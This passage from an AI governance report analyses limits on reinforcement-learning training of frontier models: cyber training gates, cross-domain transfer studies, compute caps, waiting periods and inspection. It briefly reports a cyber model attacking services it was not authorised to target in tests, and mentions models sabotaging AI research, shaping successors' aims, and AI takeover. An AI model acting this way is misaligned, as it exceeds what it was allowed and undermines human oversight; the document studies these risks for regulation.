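| Mostly direct | 10 | 15 | 60 | 90% |
| Mostly transferred | 10 | 55 | 60 | 10% |

If permitted training then adds 10 points a year, the gate delays reaching a score of 60 by four and a half years in the first case and six months in the second.

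The comparison has to start from a model fully trained in the permitted domains. Suppose hacking tasks alone would raise a model's score from 10 to 40, coding tasks alone would raise it to 45, and both together would raise it to 60. Hacking tasks would then add 30 points to an untrained model but only 15 to one already trained on coding, so a gate on hacking tasks would remove only 15 points. Experiments that train weak models on security exercises can therefore make a gate look more effective than it would be for a leading developer.

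### From mathematics to coding

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, measured transfer in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both were trained with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second Qwen run added 5,000 coding problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

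| Test | Qwen before RL | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and coding | Gemma before RL | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
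| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| HEAD-QA (health care) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 38.7 |

The mathematics run shows how much Qwen would still have improved at coding if coding were the gated domain. On LiveCodeBench, training on mathematics alone produced 5.9 of the 7.3 points that Qwen gained from training on both mathematics and coding, so a gate would have removed only about a fifth of the gain. On CodeContests, it produced 2.6 of 9.2 points, so a gate would have removed nearly three quarters.

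Even these shares depend on how the models are tested. The researchers also tested the same models on CodeContests with 1,024 attempts per problem and slightly different settings, and mathematics then accounted for 6.1 of 11.9 points, or about half. A regulator estimating how much a gate would achieve could therefore get quite different answers from one pair of training runs.

Transfer also depended on the model. After training on the same mathematics problems, Qwen got worse at using tools but better at planning, while Gemma got better at using tools but worse at planning. Gemma may have had less new skill to transfer, since it gained only 2.5 points on AIME 2024, compared with 18.8 for Qwen. Transfer measured on one company's model would be a poor guide to transfer in another's.

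The study's explanation is that RL largely changes which strategies a model chooses. Across 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before the mathematics training and 2.66 after it. On one coding problem, eight of 16 attempts had used a method called binary search, and after training all 16 did. In the study's mathematical model, with one training task and two strategies, the change carries over like this:

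new odds on another task = old odds × (growth in the odds during training)^c

The exponent c is larger when the model represents the two tasks in similar ways. Suppose a model works through cases systematically 20% of the time and guesses from a pattern 80% of the time, so the odds of working systematically are 1 to 4. Mathematics training multiplies those odds by 16. If c is 0.5, the odds on the other task are multiplied by 16^0.5, or 4, and the model works systematically half the time. This helps if the other task rewards systematic work and hurts if it rewards guessing. If c is 0, the odds on the other task don't change. Nobody can tell in advance what c will be from a list of domains.

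Forecasts were also weaker outside mathematics. A compute-performance curve fitted to Qwen's LiveCodeBench scores in the mathematics run had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, so the data could not determine either number. For the run with coding problems, the fitted ceiling on the same test was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. Predicting a gate's effect requires this weaker kind of forecast, because the effect depends on how much skill transfers from other training.

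If a program can check whether an attack worked, an attacker can have a model try hundreds of times, so the model may not need to succeed on the first attempt. With 1,024 attempts, Qwen solved 63.1% of the CodeContests problems before any RL, 63.7% after RL on mathematics, and 60.5% after RL on mathematics and coding. Coding practice made success more frequent but didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts. If cyber skill worked the same way, a gate would make attacks require more attempts but prevent few of them. However, on BoxNet, a planning task that the model rarely solved before RL, training on mathematics and coding raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 67%. Attacks on well-protected systems are probably more like BoxNet, because models without the relevant training rarely succeed at them.

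### Other tests of transfer

Domains may differ because some appear more often in pretraining than others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six domains. Mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved when the model trained on other domains. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables are rarer, and they improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. Within mathematics and coding, training on other domains helped more readily with easier tests. A gate should therefore work best on skills that are rare in pretraining and on hard tasks.

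*Breaking Barriers* (2025) likewise found transfer between mathematics and code but little from there to less structured domains. By contrast, *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but made coding worse. Training on code improved results on most other tests for a model that already followed instructions. It sometimes led a base model, which had only been pretrained, to give answers in a format the graders could not read.

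Such problems with format can also inflate the gain in the trained domain. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions. The model's score rose by 27.3 points on GPQA, a science test, compared with 3.6 on a logic test and 2.3 on puzzles. This gap may overstate how much the skill stays in its domain, because at least 15 of the 27 points only brought the model from 9.6% up to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Those points probably came from learning to give answers in the expected form, which a leading developer's model can already do before any gated training begins.

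### Where cyber skill comes from

Cyber tasks require many of the same skills as ordinary software work, including reading unfamiliar code, running tools and recovering from errors. The best evidence that skill carries over is that Claude Opus 5 improved at cyber tasks although Anthropic did not train it on them. This doesn't show how large the gain from direct training would have been, because Anthropic has not published results for a version trained on cyber tasks.

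The origin of Claude Mythos Preview's skill is more disputed. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) instead hypothesizes that Mythos was the first model to get serious RL on cyberattacks and that most of its improvement came from that training. It argues that cyberattacks suit RL almost perfectly. This makes direct training plausible, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic did it. The Opus 5 result makes the hypothesis less necessary, since a Claude model can evidently get much better at hacking without such training.

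In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra, then an unreleased model, had made significant advances in coding as an agent and in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) then rated it Critical, OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. This means that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Neither post attributes the improvement to a particular kind of training, so one skill may have carried over to the other, or OpenAI may have trained Astra on both.

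Outside tests also found a large jump in cyber capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security laboratory Irregular, reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, though not fully hardened ones. But its evasion score was barely higher than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at 52% compared with 51%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

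Earlier in the year, the UK institute had tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview and concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A common cause such as better coding could explain this, but the two companies could also have added cyber training at about the same time.

The closest to a direct comparison is between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra released in November 2026 with extra training in finding and validating exploitable flaws. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges. Blocking the extra training would apparently have reduced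 skill only a little on short tasks and more on long ones.

However, the comparison measures only the effect of the last addition. If Astra had already trained on cyber tasks, the total direct gain would be larger than the difference between the two models. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model with the same RL compute, one with cyber environments and the other with ordinary coding environments in their place. No leading developer appears to have published such a test.

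OpenAI also used the extra training to teach GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher had authorised. In a test that surrounded a hard task with easily compromised services, the model attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra had made no such attempts in a similar test, so specialised cyber training may not be the only way to teach this restraint. A regulator should still be able to approve environments that teach it, even when those environments involve real exploits.

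Studies of small models find larger direct gains. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on security exercises about breaking codes. In the two runs that gave the model hints, the share of exercises it solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by 80 percentage points. But much of what it learned was not specific to security. The share of its programs that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 training steps, and the share of its answers in the right format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50. A frontier model learns to write working programs and follow a format from ordinary coding tasks, so the same exercises would add much less to it.

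Training on a mixture of domains makes it harder to tell whether skills stay within the domain that was trained. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on a mixture of cybersecurity, mathematics and instruction-following tasks. The RL added 5.8 and 9.7 points on two tests of security analysis, and 36.1 and 45.1 points on two general tests that require combining several facts. Without a run that left out the security tasks, we can't tell how much those tasks contributed to the security gains. The security tests also measured threat analysis, which is a poor proxy for skill at attacking.

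The evidence from frontier models is less controlled than these studies, but it is more relevant to a gate, which would apply to models that can already code well. That evidence suggests that a gate on cyber RL would now remove less than half of the skill at finding flaws. The gate might remove a larger part of the skill at long attacks, where GPT-6 Cyber had a clearer advantage.

### Biology and AI research

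Anthropic treats biology and cyber alike when it releases a model, and says the safeguards in Claude Fable 5 block high-risk work in both. A gate on training could affect the two very differently, because most paid work for AI models involves software and little of it involves handling microbes. Ordinary RL should therefore transfer less to biology than to cyber.

The October 2026 study is only weak evidence for this. Training on mathematics and coding changed both models' health-care scores by less than a point. But the researchers scored that test by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each answer, without letting it reason first, so they could have missed an improvement in reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which covers several sciences, Qwen gained up to 7.3 points and Gemma lost 2.2. None of these tests measures the ability to plan or carry out dangerous laboratory work.

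Even if little skill carries over between domains, a gate on biology RL would not remove what a model learns about biology from textbooks and papers in pretraining. It would mainly restrict practice at using that knowledge, such as designing an experiment and correcting it after a failure. Limiting the knowledge itself would require a rule about pretraining data.

Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, which developers also train models to do for ordinary customers. Skills from that training probably transfer to AI research even more than to cyber, although no study here measures this. If so, a gate on training tasks labelled as AI research would do little to carry out California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement unless it also covered a large part of software engineering.

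## How developers could respond to each limit and what an inspector could check

A developer that runs into a limit on one input to RL can often improve its model through another. Suppose a developer has already trained the 100-billion-parameter model from the worked example, using 10^24 FLOPs of RL on 10,000 tasks. None of the tasks involve hacking, and the graders pass 5% of wrong attempts. For the next version, the developer will start again from the same pretrained model, and it is considering four plans:

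- Plan A doubles the operations to 2 × 10^24 and keeps the same tasks.
- Plan B keeps the operations at 10^24 but uses 100,000 tasks, with graders that pass only 0.1% of wrong attempts.
- Plan C keeps the operations at 10^24 and adds 500 tasks in which the model breaks into computer systems.
- Plan D halves the operations to 5 × 10^23 and uses a new algorithm that needs only a quarter of the operations to reach any given score.

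In the table, the numerical limits are a little above the current run: 1.5 × 10^24 for both operations and effective compute, 20,000 tasks, and a capability score slightly higher than the current model's. The loss limit forbids any pretrained model that predicts text better than the current one. "Yes" means the limit would stop or delay the plan.

| Limit | A: twice the operations | B: more tasks, better graders | C: added cyber tasks | D: better algorithm |
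|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL operations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Effective compute, factor fixed in advance | Yes | No | No | Only once the regulator has rated the algorithm |
| Effective compute, measured from results | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | No | No | No | No |
| Capability index | Depends on the curve | Probably | Probably not | Depends on the curve |
| Number of tasks | No | Yes | No | No |
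| Graders may pass at most 1% of wrong attempts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gate on offensive cyber training | No | No | Yes, until the regulator permits it | No |

A limit on operations allows plan D, although D produces as good a model as plan A. If the current run stopped at the midpoint of the invented curve, which has a starting score of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.60 and a steepness of 2, it scored 0.40. Plan A doubles the operations and raises the score to 0.52. Plan D uses a new algorithm whose midpoint is four times lower, so it reaches the same score with half the current operations.

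If the current run had continued to four times the midpoint, either plan would raise the score only from 0.58 to 0.59. A limit on the capability index would therefore probably stop both A and D in the first case but neither in the second. That is reasonable, because neither plan would add much capability in the second case.

If efficiency factors are fixed in advance, plan D is legal until the regulator tests the new algorithm and gives it a factor of 4. Plan B stays legal even then, because the algorithm's factor doesn't account for improvements in tasks and graders. The regulator could rate those too, but it would have to do so for every new collection of tasks before training.

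Plan B's gains would probably show up in measured results, though their size is hard to predict. The better graders would reward far fewer wrong attempts on hard tasks. The extra tasks would help most if the model had already learned nearly everything it could from the old ones, as in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues.

Plan C is hard to detect with general measures because it brings the total to only 10,500 tasks, and better hacking may hardly change an average over many benchmarks. A dedicated cyber test would be better at detecting it and would also detect skill that transfers from ordinary coding, which the gate misses. However, the test needs a trained model to run on.

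Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so a limit on it allows either all four plans or none. The grader standard stops plans A, C and D because they use the old graders, and it would have stopped the current run too. But it allows plan B, which may produce the most capable model of the four.

A regulator could combine several limits. Caps on operations and tasks, together with a cyber gate, would stop plans A, B and C, but developers would then have a strong reason to look for algorithms like the one in plan D. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly argues that all limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree on but fairly easy to game. Leicht would combine them with safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing and with limits on how much progress it may make at a time.

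### Unused progress

Suppose a regulator caps the capability index, and the developer finds the algorithm in plan D while the cap is in force. The developer can't use the algorithm to exceed the cap, but it can save it for later and keep looking for others. This unused progress is often called overhang. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) warns that overhang could lead to sudden bursts of capability once regulators allow new training runs, and that Chinese developers could steal the methods or other companies could pick them up.

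The jump could be large. Estimates by Tadepalli and by Ho and colleagues suggest that efficiency improves 2.5-fold to sixfold a year. At those rates, two years under a cap would multiply it by 6 to 36. A 36-fold gain is worth about 0.6 units on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and o1. New chips bought in those two years would add to the jump. The estimate assumes that research continues at its old pace, which is doubtful if researchers can't use stronger models.

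Under a cap on operations, by contrast, the developer can use a better algorithm immediately, so capability rises while the cap is in force. The developer accumulates fewer unused methods and mainly accumulates chips instead.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can return to roughly where it would have been. A regulator has some control over how suddenly the limit ends, because it can raise the cap in small steps. It has much less control over leaked algorithms, since a rival in another country could use a stolen one whatever the domestic cap.

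Nobody can measure the stock of unused methods accurately while the cap lasts, because small runs underrate methods that work best at scale. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some of these methods even worsen performance in small runs. The jump in capability when the cap ends could therefore be larger than expected, or smaller if researchers have discarded such methods.

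A pause can avoid the problem if it covers research as well as large training runs. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) distinguishes a pause on frontier training runs alone from one that also stops small-scale research on capabilities. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is the narrower kind, since smaller-scale research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though its model probably understates the delay slightly.

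### Capping the share of compute spent on research

Dean and Larsen propose slowing the research itself by letting a company spend at most 15% of its compute on improving capabilities. In their example, a company today spends 64% on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers, and the rest goes to safety research, safeguards and idle chips. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would cause about a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", in which AI research done by AI speeds itself up.

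They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more lasting system. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any given detail.

The proposal relies on audited disclosures. Under the scheme Dean and Larsen describe, a company logs each job's GPU-hours, chip type, owner, and the code and data or the model it uses. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs. Work counts as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer.

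The company would publish, perhaps every two weeks, how it divided its compute, the estimated error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. The disclosure would start as part of the company's safety framework under SB 53 and later move to documents that carry real legal liability, such as financial reports.

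A single RL run would appear in two parts of this log. Model updates fall under research and development, while rollouts fall under internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. Rollouts count towards the cap when they help train a more capable model, and they can take most of a run's chip time. The log would therefore mark internal inference that feeds into training, so that an auditor can match the rollouts to the run.

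Such a cap would permit all four plans, but they would all draw on the same allowance. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. With the cap at 64%, the current run's 2.8 million chip-hours would use the whole research allowance for less than two days. At 15%, the run would take nearly eight days, and plan A would take nearly sixteen. The experiments needed to develop plan D's algorithm would count too, so the company would have to choose between finding better methods and training larger models.

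Plan B is the most awkward case. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would ignore activities that use very little compute. If human experts write the new tasks and graders, that work barely appears in the log, although training on the tasks does. For work that uses a lot of compute, they prefer to count too much as capabilities research, because counting too little would let a company speed up progress outside the cap.

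The effect of a cap on speed depends on how much research needs compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute falls from 64% to 15% of the total and labour stays the same, progress slows to 52% of its former speed. But AI systems that do research also run on the restricted compute, and if labour fell in the same proportion, progress would slow to 23% of its former speed. Tadepalli concludes that research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which supports rules that restrict research compute.

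In an earlier model, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithmic progress also depends on compute for experiments. If compute grows half as fast in this model, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The paper describes its assumption as contestable because it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

A cap on research's share of compute also allows more research compute as the company buys chips. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, but if the company doubled its chips every year, it would be back to the old amount in just over two years. A regulator could lower the cap over time or limit the absolute amount of research compute instead.

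Another objection is that cutting capabilities research may add little if a laboratory can take compute for safety research from customers instead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can take it from either source. In the main scenario, early safety research with compute taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. However, the model's regulator can delay each capability only until a deadline, which limits what slower research can achieve.

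Gan's result is still a reason to watch safety spending. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts capabilities research to 19% and customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, while other research, including safety, gets only 11%. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) instead proposes minimum shares of perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so auditors would not have to judge which work was really about safety.

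Some groups would wait before imposing any such restriction. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks, and moving resources away from that research only if a company crosses a threshold. This would avoid slowing harmless research, but auditors and logs would have to be in place before any company crossed one.

### Waiting periods for new models

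Under a waiting period, a developer may train a new model but must wait a set time before using it to develop the next one. All four plans would be legal. If plan A produced a model that advanced the frontier, the developer would have to continue its research with an older model until the period ended.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends speed limits as one of five principles for legislation. It suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on improving capabilities.

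Lifland estimates that if companies applied the 60-to-90-day wait to every improved model from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later and automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait over the same period, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

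Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over the six further generations of Claude that Häggström optimistically assumes, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland thinks the experiment has some value, partly as practice. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, which would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its aims.

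*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post by Lifland and Dean, rates research-compute caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. Lifland and Dean would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more lasting structural benefits. They think the two are close enough in value that advocates should push for whichever is clearly more feasible politically.

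### What an inspector would have to see

The limits differ in what an inspector needs to see and in how early anyone knows the result.

| Limit | What the inspector must see | When the quantity is known |
|---|---|---|
| RL operations | Hardware logs and token counts | Estimate before training, total afterwards |
| Effective compute | Hardware logs, training code and comparison runs | Before training if the factor is fixed, otherwise during or after |
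| Pretraining loss | The pretrained model, tested on fresh text | After pretraining and before RL |
| Capability index | The model itself, with its best tools | During RL and afterwards |
| Tasks and graders | An inventory, with samples of tasks and grader code | Before training, with updates during it |
| Cyber gate | The inventory, grader code and the trained model | Before training for the tasks, afterwards for the skill |
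| Share of research compute | Records of every job and every chip | At each disclosure |
| Waiting period | Training dates and the model used in each internal job | After training |

Effective compute takes the most work to check for a single run. From plan D's hardware logs, an inspector could learn only that the developer used 5 × 10^23 FLOPs. An inspector who read the training code could see that the algorithm had changed, but would need a comparison run to measure how much the change helped. Matching plan D with the old algorithm would take 2 × 10^24 FLOPs, four times as many as plan D used. Smaller comparison runs would use less compute but be less reliable.

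The inventory of tasks also has to stay current, because a list that was accurate on the first day could miss much of what the model practised later. For a gate, an inspector would need to check new tasks before the developer used them.

Nearly every limit also depends on knowing where all the company's chips are and what they are running. Lifland divides this into checking that the jobs an auditor can see match the company's claims and checking that there are no other jobs. Even a waiting period requires both, because an auditor has to confirm that no internal job uses the new model. An inspector who sees only the records of one declared training run can check that run but can't rule out an undeclared one.

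Dean and Larsen consider their basic auditing method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to get around it. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a reported research share of 15% could really be 21%. The cap would still cut the research share by about two thirds from 64%, but officials could not enforce small differences.

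Access over time matters as much as access to the model for measuring capability. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR recently used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees to assess how quickly Anthropic's capabilities were improving. An assessor who arrived after a model was finished would have little chance of doing the same within a 14-day wait. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised would already be inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they would also monitor how the company allocates its compute.

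### The cost in secrecy

Hardware logs reveal the size of a company's runs, loss reveals how fast its pretraining is improving, and an inventory of environments would reveal its commercial priorities. A cyber gate carries a different risk, because its records could include working attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The training code is probably most valuable to a competitor, since an algorithm like the one in plan D could double a rival's effective compute at half the cost.

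Companies can show such material to inspectors without making it public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted evidence, but outsiders have to trust its judgement on those points.

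Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also a reason to limit what inspectors see. If an inspector's copy of the training code leaked, other developers, including those in countries with no limit, could use the methods immediately. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the code only on the company's premises and systems. A cap on operations would rarely require them to read the code.
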